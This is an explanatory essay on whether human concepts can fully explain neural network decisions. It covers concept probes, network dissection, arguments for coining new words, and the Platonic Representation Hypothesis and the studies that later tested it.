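# Can human concepts fully explain what a neural network decides?

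## What a complete explanation in human concepts would be

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the layout of those steps and the procedure that tunes them, but they do not specify what the program learns to respond to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

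Interpretability research tries to find out what neural networks have learned. One family of its methods, concept-based explanation, explains a network's decisions using concepts people already have. For example, a network might have labelled a picture a zebra because of the stripes, or a tissue sample malignant because of the tumour's grade. Researchers disagree about whether a list of such concepts could ever account for everything a network decides, partly because they mean different things by "account for" and "could ever".

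### From an input to a decision

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the layer before. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the brightness of the pixels and the last outputs a score for each class, such as cat, dog or cow. The class with the highest score is the decision. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input.

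Training sets the weights. The procedure starts from random ones, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody enters "stripes" or "wheel" at any point. Training can exploit whatever discriminative structure the data contain, meaning any regularity that helps to tell one class from another. The form of the network does little to narrow this down: by the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single layer between input and output, if that layer is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function. (The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question.)

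If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations for one photograph are 500 numbers, which together give a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in this space is a set of weights, one for each neuron, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how far along that direction the photograph lies.

An example with three neurons shows why directions matter. Suppose three photographs of striped things produce the activations (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 3), and three photographs of plain things produce (3, 0, 3), (0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 0). No single neuron separates the striped from the plain, because each neuron is high for some photographs of both kinds. But the sum of the first two activations minus the third is 3 for every striped photograph and 0 for every plain one, so the information about stripes lies along the direction (1, 1, −1).

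In this toy case stripes have a distributed representation, meaning that a pattern over several units carries the feature and no single unit does. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described such representations in 1986. The essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation (dog heads, curves, fur) and its vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content. The vehicle may be one neuron or a direction across hundreds of neurons. A feature is harder to find when its vehicle is spread over many neurons, but that alone does not prevent us from naming it.

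To find a direction, researchers use a linear probe. They collect inputs that show a concept and inputs that do not, run both sets through the trained network, record the activations of one layer, and fit the weighted sum that best separates the two sets. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a widely used version, the concept activation vector, which amounts to solving

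$$\min_{c,\,b}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(y_j,\ a(x_j)\cdot c + b\big)$$

Here $a(x_j)$ is the list of activations for example $x_j$, the label $y_j$ is 1 if the example shows the concept and 0 if it does not, $L$ is a penalty for misclassifying an example, and $b$ sets the threshold. The resulting $c$ is the concept's direction. Researchers then test whether the direction matters to a class by nudging the activations along $c$ and counting the share of the class's images whose class score rises.

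An accurate probe shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but not that the later layers use it. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the probe may have found the direction for orange instead. A linear probe will also miss any feature that the network doesn't represent as a direction. Users of the method mostly accept this limitation because looking for directions has worked surprisingly often.

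### Concepts, human concepts and two tests

Much of the literature leaves "concept" undefined, which makes claims about what networks have learned hard to test. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben tries to fix this in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), since published as a chapter of Durán and Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026). He defines concepts by what they do and leaves open what they ultimately are. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London. It also gives abilities to whoever has it, so a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never met before. Having a concept comes in degrees, since the same child may manage positive numbers and fail at negative ones.

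On this account, a human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" was not one a hundred years ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had a rich set of concepts that nobody now understands. The definition is also very easy to meet. A sign that a single pathologist recognises and can describe to colleagues counts, even if no patient could follow the description, so an explanation can be complete in human concepts and still be useless to the person it concerns.

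Freiesleben then gives two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must take away or change the concept's role in the prediction. For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. The part can be any variable, parameter or combination of them, so a direction in activation space can qualify as well as a single neuron.

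The second test matters most, because many celebrated findings address only the first. In a study of image classifiers, David Bau and colleagues matched individual units to labelled regions of pictures, and in one network they linked as many as 37 units to "airplane". Freiesleben points out that they counted a match when the overlap between the unit's active region and the labelled region was as low as 4%, and that even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. When the same group later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is an extrapolation, and units that can substitute for one another might well matter more together than singly. Still, these results give little support to the idea that each concept has its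 own neuron.

Even a part that passes both tests may be mislabeled. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). Researchers identify concepts in networks from instances, and any finite set of instances fits several meanings. Räz notes that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. In photographs of airfields, both descriptions pick out the same objects. An explanation that lists "plane" would look complete for those photographs but would fail if the network were given a similar shiny tube that wasn't a plane.

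### Accuracy, decisions and understanding

Suppose a network labels 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. Researchers then build a second program that receives only a list of human concepts for each photograph (stripes yes, wheel no, and so on), and it also labels 90 correctly. The concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, but they may be far from matching its decisions. If the two programs make their ten mistakes on different photographs, they disagree about 20 of the 100. Those 20 include every photograph the network misread, which are the cases that someone investigating its mistakes wants explained.

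Completeness can mean how well concepts recover the model's predictions or how well they predict the true labels, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Yeh and colleagues introduce their completeness score as a measure of how well concepts recover the model's prediction, but their formula measures agreement with the true labels. The residual is whatever part of the network's computation or output a set of concepts does not account for.

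An explanation that lacks only a few concepts can still leave a large residual. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case, a model whose inputs are independent coin tosses and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Someone who knows every toss but one can do no better than guess the output. Real classifiers are rarely this sensitive to a single missing concept.

An exact copy of a neural network would reproduce all its decisions without explaining any of them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out that researchers already have the complete arithmetic that leads from a network's input to its output, and that nobody regards this as a sufficient explanation. They compare it with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped connection by connection without thereby learning how it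 works. The philosopher Florian Boge opens a 2023 article with a similar remark from a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game. The staff member wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict a protein's structure from its sequence without directly increasing their understanding of how the two relate.

A complete explanation in human concepts would have to reproduce the network's decisions, including its mistakes, from concepts the network really uses, and do so in terms a person can follow. These requirements are hard to meet together. Hewitt and colleagues observe that successful words leave out detail; no language has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody could use it twice. A description detailed enough to settle every decision risks becoming a list of such particulars, while one that a person can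 hold in mind, such as "this program will give up pieces for a better position", leaves most individual decisions open.

### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google who helped develop the concept activation vector, pictured the gap between human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. One, M, contains what machines represent, and the other, H, contains what humans represent. The overlap holds what both have, H minus M what only humans have, and M minus H what only machines have. A complete explanation in present human concepts requires that nothing in M minus H affects the network's decisions. The abstract of Kim's 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, calls for a language that would let people learn from AI systems, though it would be imperfect, like any language.

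Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, complain that most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap. Their standard example of what this leaves out is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. The example is only suggestive. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, new reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. They count both the second and the third as superhuman knowledge. The two differ a good deal for the question of completeness, since an unfamiliar combination of familiar concepts might still have a full description in familiar words.

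Drawing the circles with clean outlines also oversimplifies. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts which seem to lie in the overlap would turn out to differ on close inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers reported in 2017 that one neuron in a language model tracked sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. The neuron correlated reasonably well with human judgements, but it probably doesn't track quite what people mean by sentiment. Nobody knows how large M minus H is, either. Freiesleben speculates that, for pure prediction, the useful concepts people do not use outnumber those they do.

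### Three claims

H can grow, so the statement that human concepts cannot fully explain what networks decide splits into three claims of rising strength.

The claim about present vocabulary is that the concepts people have now are not enough to explain every decision networks make. Hewitt and colleagues defend a version of this claim and propose coining new words. The obvious objection is that people often extend their knowledge with longer descriptions instead of new words. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at cumbersome length. Their case for new words then rests on convenience. Without the word "house", people could still describe a house each time, but they would not go on to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". Much of the argument therefore concerns the lack of a handy word, which is a milder complaint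 than the lack of any workable description.

The claim about extended vocabulary is that human concepts would not suffice even after people name what they find inside networks. This could be true even if people could understand every individual feature. There might be too many features to name, the search methods might miss some, or the residual might consist of very many small adjustments, none worth naming.

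A stronger claim about human limits is that people could never grasp some of the features networks use, however they were explained. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for machine concepts that resist all effective translation, not for those that people could learn with effort or a good explanation. According to the paper, the whole field depends on the conjecture that alien concepts are nearly absent from the computations that matter. Räz allows that people may be unable to comprehend some internal content but gives no example, and Freiesleben leaves the question open.

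Writers often cite evidence for the first claim as if it supported the third. Hewitt and colleagues, arguing that the gap between M and H will not close by itself, cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that people disregard but that change a network's answer. Faint noise, for instance, can turn a "panda" into a "gibbon". They write that people "will not be able to reason over" such cases. The panda example shows that the network responds to something people do not currently use, but not that people could never learn to recognise it. Hewitt and colleagues also describe the unfamiliar chess ideas that Schut and colleagues drew from the program AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable", using "alien" in nearly the opposite of its stricter sense. These ideas support the first claim, but because people can learn them, they are evidence against the third, at least in this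 case.

The third claim is also much harder to establish. If one person learns a feature and can explain it to others, we know that people can learn it, but one person's failure to learn it may only be due to poor teaching.

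## The argument from partial knowledge and the reply that features can be named later

The usual argument that our present vocabulary can't fully explain a network's decisions starts with how networks learn. Training keeps whatever reduces the error, whether or not anyone has a word for it. People have coined words for their own purposes, such as finding food, trading and gossiping. A network with enough data will therefore learn some predictive features that have no name, and any list of named concepts will omit them.

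The first premise has good support. Freiesleben puts it in terms of the optimal predictor. Once engineers have decided how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, the statistics of the data determine the best answer for every input. If all mistakes are penalised equally, the best answer is the most probable class. This definition does not refer to concepts. No theorem yet guarantees that training gets a network close to the optimal predictor, but he thinks the record of networks on images, text, speech and tables shows that they often get close. A network that does so must be using any regularity that would add much to its accuracy, or something else that carries the same information.

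Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, gave the second premise a well-known form in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). She writes that some systems are opaque because companies keep them secret, and some because few people can read code. But even an expert with full access can find a system opaque, because optimising over a very large number of dimensions doesn't match how people reason and find meaning in things. In one of her examples, a small network recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a 7 as a horizontal bar with a diagonal stroke below it, but the network does not break the task into parts this way. If she is right, we have no reason to expect a network's intermediate steps to match ours. Some may match anyway, and a step that doesn't may still have a description.

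A feature can lack a name because no single word stands for it, or because no description in existing words could pick it out. Nearly everything lacks a name in the first sense. Twenty yes-or-no traits can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and even if all twenty traits have names, hardly any of the combinations will. If a network responds to one of those combinations, we need a long phrase to describe it, but no new concept. Only features that lack a name in the second sense would make a decision impossible to explain in the concepts we have, and it is much less obvious that networks use them.

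### Sweaters, shoes and features people do not use

Freiesleben asks how a network might tell sweaters from shoes. It could use definitional features, such as the shape that makes something a shoe. It could also use clues that make one class more likely, including some that people use, such as laces or the pleats of a sweater, and some that people don't, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Or it could use spurious features, which separate the classes in one collection of photographs but not in general. Background colour would be a spurious feature if the photographer had put all the shoes on white paper.

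He concludes that networks use all four. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one image task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of the first dataset. He takes adversarial examples as evidence that networks also use reliable clues that people ignore. He guesses that people ignore the texture of the sweaters because other features predict better and are easier to see from a distance.

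Only part of this list helps the argument from partial knowledge. Spurious features often have names already. In a case he cites, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and explaining that takes no new vocabulary. The argument rests mainly on the clues people do not use, but people can have a name for a feature without using it for a given task. His own example is the texture of a sweater. Most people do not recognise a sweater by its texture, but knitters use and discuss knitted textures all the time, so "ribbed" is a human concept by his definition.

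The same difference affects his speculation that useful concepts people do not use outnumber those they do. If every combination of traits counts as a concept, this is certainly true but harmless, because the combinations can be described. If the term covers only features that existing descriptions cannot capture, nobody knows how many there are. Their number also matters less than their effect on decisions. A thousand unnamed features that each change one decision in a million leave a much smaller residual than a single feature that changes one in five.

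### A worked example with two birds

Suppose a network sorts photographs of two bird species that appear equally often. Birdwatchers have a name for one trait, C, such as a pale stripe above the eye, which indicates the right species 80% of the time. The feathers also have a texture, T, that nobody has named, which indicates the right species 95% of the time. Within each species, whether T is misleading is independent of whether C is.

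When the two clues disagree, T is right for 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all birds and C is right for 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. T is more likely to be right in every disagreement, so the network does best by following T and ignoring C.

Now suppose someone tries to explain the network using only C. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the uncertainty about which of two equally likely species a bird belongs to is exactly 1 bit. Write $Y$ for the species. The uncertainty that remains once we know C is

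$$H(Y\mid C) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72\ \text{bits}.$$

So C removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty. Someone who goes by C identifies 80% of the birds correctly, against the network's 95%, and gives the same answer as the network for

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 77\%$$

of them, counting the birds that both get right and the birds that both get wrong. The mismatch is worst among the network's mistakes. Out of 100 birds it misidentifies five, and C leads to the same mistake on only one of the five.

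Even 77% overstates how much C explains. The network does not use the eye stripe, so removing any part of the network that registers eye stripes would change no decision. The eye stripe matches the network's decisions so often only because C and T both track the species. A researcher who tested only known concepts could report that the eye stripe accounts for 77% of the decisions when it accounts for none.

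Adding T to the list completes the explanation, because someone who knows T can reproduce every decision the network makes, including its mistakes. The two traits don't fully determine a bird's species, so knowing both still leaves about 0.23 bits of uncertainty about it. An explanation of the network doesn't have to remove that uncertainty, because it only has to account for the network's decisions.

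The example favours the argument because the birdwatchers have only one trait to work with. If they had seven, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, a simple majority vote would correctly identify 96.7% of the birds, more than T does alone. The best possible network would still use T, but only to settle votes that split four to three, and would reach 98.8%. T would still help and still have no name, but a majority vote without it would differ from the network on about three decisions in 100, instead of 23 with one trait. (Real traits are rarely independent, so seven of them would usually do worse than this.) The premises therefore imply that a list of named concepts may omit something, but we would have to measure how much.

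### What a name would have to do

The natural reply is that the birdwatchers can find T in the trained network and give it a name, such as "frell". But if "frell" means only "whatever makes this network choose the first species", the name explains nothing, even though it matches the network perfectly. For it to explain the choice, people must be able to recognise frell without using the network.

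Observers don't need to read the texture perfectly. Suppose a trained observer's reading agrees with the network's 90% of the time, and the disagreements are random. The observer will predict 90% of the network's decisions and identify 86% of the birds, so frell is better than the eye stripe on both measures. At 80% agreement, frell would still explain the network better, since the eye stripe matches only 77% of its decisions, but the observer would identify more birds by using the eye stripe.

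A name also has to hold for birds unlike the ones from which people learned it. Räz's shiny tube, which looks like a plane in every photograph of an airfield, shows how a name can fail to do so. And it helps if the name connects to other things we know. If frell turns out to come from a feather structure that sheds water, we can predict that it will be more common in wet habitats. Without such links, people can use the name to predict the network's decisions but learn little about why it works.

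There are several ways to convey the feature to people. The simplest is a long description in existing words, such as "fine dark bars about a millimetre apart that fade towards the tip". Anyone who reads the language can use it, but some descriptions may be too long to apply before the bird flies away. A set of examples, with 50 feathers that have the texture and 50 that lack it, suits features that people can see but struggle to describe. However, two pupils may form different ideas of frell from the same examples. A new word is convenient once somebody understands the feature, but learning the word isn't enough to understand it. As Hewitt and colleagues put it, being able to refer to a concept does not mean that we understand it.

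The feature might also have a mathematical description, such as how strongly brightness varies at a certain spacing. People already use many concepts of this kind. Statisticians, for example, use standard deviation every day and can explain it to students, even though nobody can see it. But a formula helps only if it is much simpler than the network, because otherwise it just repeats the network's arithmetic, which we already have.

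All of this assumes that someone has already found the feature. Freiesleben points out that concept activation vectors cannot reveal which non-human concepts a network relies on, because the user must first supply examples of the concept. The reply therefore depends on methods that search a network for features without starting from a list of concepts.

A feature that has no name today may have one next year, so the limits of our present vocabulary do not show that an extended vocabulary would also fall short. But the reply that we can name features later is very hard to refute, because any failure so far is compatible with success later. Treating it as a guarantee assumes that people can find and learn every important feature, which is the point in dispute. To make the reply testable, its proponents would have to specify how many of a network's decisions the new names should account for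 and how much work finding them may take.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argued for coining new words in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They accept the claim about present vocabulary, but their programme makes sense only if the claim about human limits is false for most of what matters. They borrow the idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. On their account, a successful new word refers to a concept within that range, though they do not argue that every machine concept lies within it.

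Hewitt and colleagues write that they take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise. Their paper is better read as advice on what to do if that difference is large. It illustrates the difference with Go and chess and reports small experiments in which a language model learns a new word, but it cannot count as independent evidence that the difference is large.

The advice is partly meant to counter researchers' bias towards finding human concepts in networks. If they call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to stop asking how it differs from sentiment. With a fresh label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", they are more likely to keep asking. This seems right when the match is loose, but if a feature agrees with "striped" in 99 cases out of 100, readers learn far more from "striped" than from an invented word.

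The paper also answers four rival views, one of which is that existing words suffice. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this and argue instead that new words are more convenient, so the "can't" in their title is too strong. But descriptions in existing words can become too long to use. If each feature takes a page to describe, an explanation involving 30 features takes 30 pages, and few people could keep all of that in mind while working through a single decision.

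Another rival view is that we need an exhaustive map of a network's features and what each one does. One objection is that such maps do not scale well to larger models, and another again compares them to the roundworm's wiring diagram. The first is a fair point about the resources mapping takes, though better tools could change that. The second is weaker because the worm's diagram records only which neurons connect, whereas the proposed map would also give each feature's function, which is the part meant to explain the network.

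Some researchers would rather describe a network's mechanism exactly than use abstractions. Hewitt and colleagues ask where such a description would stop: at layers, single units, the code, the silicon or the atoms. A reasonable answer is the arithmetic, because any machine that carries out the same arithmetic gives the same decisions. But a large model's arithmetic runs to billions of steps, and nobody can follow those without grouping them, so Hewitt and colleagues are still right that abstraction is needed. They also object that the exact approach only looks for human concepts in machines. It need not, because a researcher who traces a mechanism without starting from a list of concepts is well placed to find one that has no human counterpart.

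The remaining rival view is that the problem will go away as models grow, because their concepts will converge on ours. Hewitt and colleagues answer that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since by definition we do not know how to do what we can't do. Their second point assumes that superhuman results come from unfamiliar concepts, but a pocket calculator uses only concepts that schoolchildren know and still multiplies better than anyone alive. Whether concepts converge is an empirical question, and a good deal of evidence on it has appeared since 2024.

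### Whether networks will converge on human concepts

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, they arrive at the same internal representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks infer the real things from them.

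Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For each item $i$ in a collection they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network's activation space and work out the share that the two sets have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)$ is the set of neighbours in network $a$ and $\mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)$ the set in network $b$. The average over all items is 1 if the networks always pick the same neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models'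 arrangement of the pictures. But the highest score was 0.16, and they leave open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which further limits the representations they are likely to learn.

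They also work out an idealised case. Imagine a world of separate events, and a network that learns to judge whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best such network has a representation $f$ in which

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c .$$

The left side is the similarity of the two observations inside the network. The fraction compares how often $x_a$ turns up near $x_b$ with how often it turns up in general, and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the pictures and the captions co-occur in the same pattern, so a picture network and a caption network must end up with the same similarities. The proof depends on this one-to-one matching, which does not hold in the real world. For example, a reviewer offered Huh and colleagues the sentence "I believe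 in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

Even if the hypothesis were entirely true, it would not establish the rival view. Suppose two networks learn the birds separately and both follow T. They agree with each other on every bird, but with the birdwatcher on 77%. Networks are supposed to converge on a statistical model of the world, and the world contains many regularities that nobody has named. Convergence would help with naming, because a name for a feature in one network would be useful for the others too, but the features would still need names.

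The rival view holds only if networks converge with people, and there is some evidence that they do. Huh and colleagues cite matches between networks and brain recordings, and they show that how often colours occur together, in images and in text, yields roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models represent meaning in a shared way that reflects fine distinctions in human judgements. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if brains share the same representation, the hypothesis predicts that larger models, models with broader training and models that handle both images and text should all match brain data better. But Huh and colleagues warn that people's wish to build human-like systems could itself produce human-like representations. They also say that special-purpose systems,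 such as one that predicts protein structure, might not converge at all.

Later tests have narrowed the original hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noticed that the comparison of vision with language used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In such a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the same in both networks because there is only one other car. With more cars, the nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose in a vision model but one of the same make in a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood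 grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items, which means that the two kinds of model share broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models still move closer to vision models. Recent models no longer follow the earlier trend when strength is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly follow it on two older measures of language prediction. Longer captions brought the language and vision models closer only up to about 100 to 250 words.

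These results bear on the argument from partial knowledge more directly than the original results did. People have words for broad categories such as "car". Below that level, vision models arrange finer details in similar ways, while language models, which learn from human words, arrange them differently. We should expect this if pictures contain consistent structure that our words do not capture well. It isn't proof, because Koepke and colleagues think the two kinds of model mostly organise the same kinds of detail differently, and a language model's arrangement of captions is a poor guide to what a person could describe if asked.

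Researchers still disagree about how to measure convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrects the scores for network size and finds little sign that the overall arrangement converges, though local neighbourhoods do. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is already a coarse measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by You, Jang and colleagues, finds that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and overall, but much less on how far apart the items are.

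A high similarity score between models may not even reflect learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that untrained models scored higher on a common similarity measure (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models represented their inputs in similar ways but then reasoned about them differently, so even a shared set of concepts for the input might not explain the models' decisions.

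*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how representations affect a model's output as well as how similar they are. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligns a language model's directions with a vision model's. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both text and images. The model then reported a different object in that region. This is better evidence than a similarity score, but because the method starts from words, it can only show agreement about things that already have a word.

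*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not establish shared content. It appeals to the disjunction problem from philosophy, which is how to decide whether a state that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, represents "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". Two networks could share such a state, and a person who saw only daytime examples would call it "horse" in both.

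The convergence we can measure is coarse and mostly between machines, so the rival view, that the gap between human and machine concepts will narrow as machines improve, lacks support at present. These studies do not show that the gap will widen either.

### Whether people could grasp every feature

Colin McGinn defended a general form of the claim about human limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some things that humans can. Human minds also evolved, so it would be surprising if they had no such limits. His example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know experiences only through introspection and the brain only through observation, and he argues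 that no concept we could form from either would connect the two.

This makes it reasonable to believe that people have some limits, but we can't infer from it where those limits are. The argument about consciousness doesn't carry over to neural networks, because it depends on a lack of access. Researchers who have a network's weights can record every activation, change any weight and run the same input repeatedly. If we can't understand a feature of such a network, the reason must be something else, such as the feature's complexity.

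David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. He reasons from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. If human thinking is universal in a similar way, other minds can surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with paper and machines. He thinks the claim that some things would remain incomprehensible to us even with such help is little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

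Deutsch's argument works well against a sharp barrier like the one between us and rats, but its step from computing to understanding is weak. With enough paper, a person could work through all of a network's arithmetic by hand without understanding its decisions any better. Deutsch would agree that executing a program differs from explaining it, but then the universality of computers can't by itself establish the universality of explainers. His allowance for memory and time also matters in practice, because a feature that takes a lifetime to learn is no use to a doctor and patient who may have ten minutes together.

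McGinn and Deutsch were not writing about features in neural networks. In the philosophy of machine learning, Boge comes closest to the claim about human limits. According to Freiesleben, Boge holds that networks do not learn concepts in the full sense but develop proxies, which function as a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its links to other concepts. Some of these proxies may stand in for scientific concepts that people have not learned and may have no access to. This view leaves open whether any such concept exists.

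Part of the dispute may be about what counts as understanding a feature. A feature might add up 10,000 weak clues, none of which matters much alone. Nobody could see it in a photograph or hold all the clues in mind. But anyone who knows what a weighted sum is could understand what kind of thing it is, just as people understand average rainfall without having read every gauge. Deutsch could count that as understanding, while someone on McGinn's side could say that we understand how the feature is calculated but not the feature itself. The definition of a human concept used so far could include this feature, since it doesn't rule out using a computer.

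## Measurements with a fixed list of human concepts

How much of what a network does can be explained by a list of concepts that people wrote before looking inside it? Computer vision researchers faced a version of this question before neural networks became dominant in their field, when they tried to recognise objects from properties that people could name.

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Ali Farhadi and colleagues wanted a program that could describe an unfamiliar object, for instance as furry and four-legged. People labelled photographs with such properties, and the program learned to detect them. But the properties did not separate all the classes. Cats and dogs, for example, are both furry and have four legs and a tail. The researchers therefore added properties that nobody had named. To create each one, the program learned to tell apart two small, randomly chosen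 groups of classes. The result might be something that dogs have and sheep lack. It could help with other classes too, but people did not know what the property was, even though they knew which objects had it.

In *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (2011), Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman asked people to name such properties. Their program looked for classes that were hard to tell apart using the existing list, found a boundary that would separate them, and showed a person photographs arranged from one side of the boundary to the other. The person either named the property or rejected it. The program learned from the answers which kinds of boundary people can usually name, and proposed more of them. This was an early case of people naming properties after a program had found them, and the list did grow. But we can't infer from it how much would stay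 unnamed, because the program avoided properties that people were likely to reject.

### Labels for single neurons

David Bau and colleagues brought the fixed list to neural networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). Their method needs pictures in which people have already marked the concepts. They assembled a collection called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. They ran the pictures through a trained network and marked, for each neuron, the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. Then they compared the neuron's region $A$ with the region $B$ that people had labelled with a concept, over the whole collection:

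$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Freiesleben complains that this threshold of 4% is far too little overlap for a neuron to stand for a concept. That is right in some cases and too harsh in others. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each lies inside the other. But if the concept covers ten times as much area as the neuron's region, as "sky" might, the score can't exceed 0.1 even if the neuron responds strongly only to sky. A score of 0.04 then means that 42% of the neuron's region lies inside the concept. Some of the low scores therefore result from how the overlap is calculated. Even so, a neuron with 58% of its strongest responses outside the sky is not a sky detector in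 any ordinary sense.

A neuron's label also depends on which pictures are used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice by the same method, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of Broden. Of 123 neurons that they labelled with both sets, 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

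The same thing happened when they explained whole classes. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts in each picture. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Concept activation vectors changed too. For 32 concepts common enough to learn from the two sets, the average similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (Two quite different directions can still sort most pictures alike, so this last result is less damaging than it looks.)

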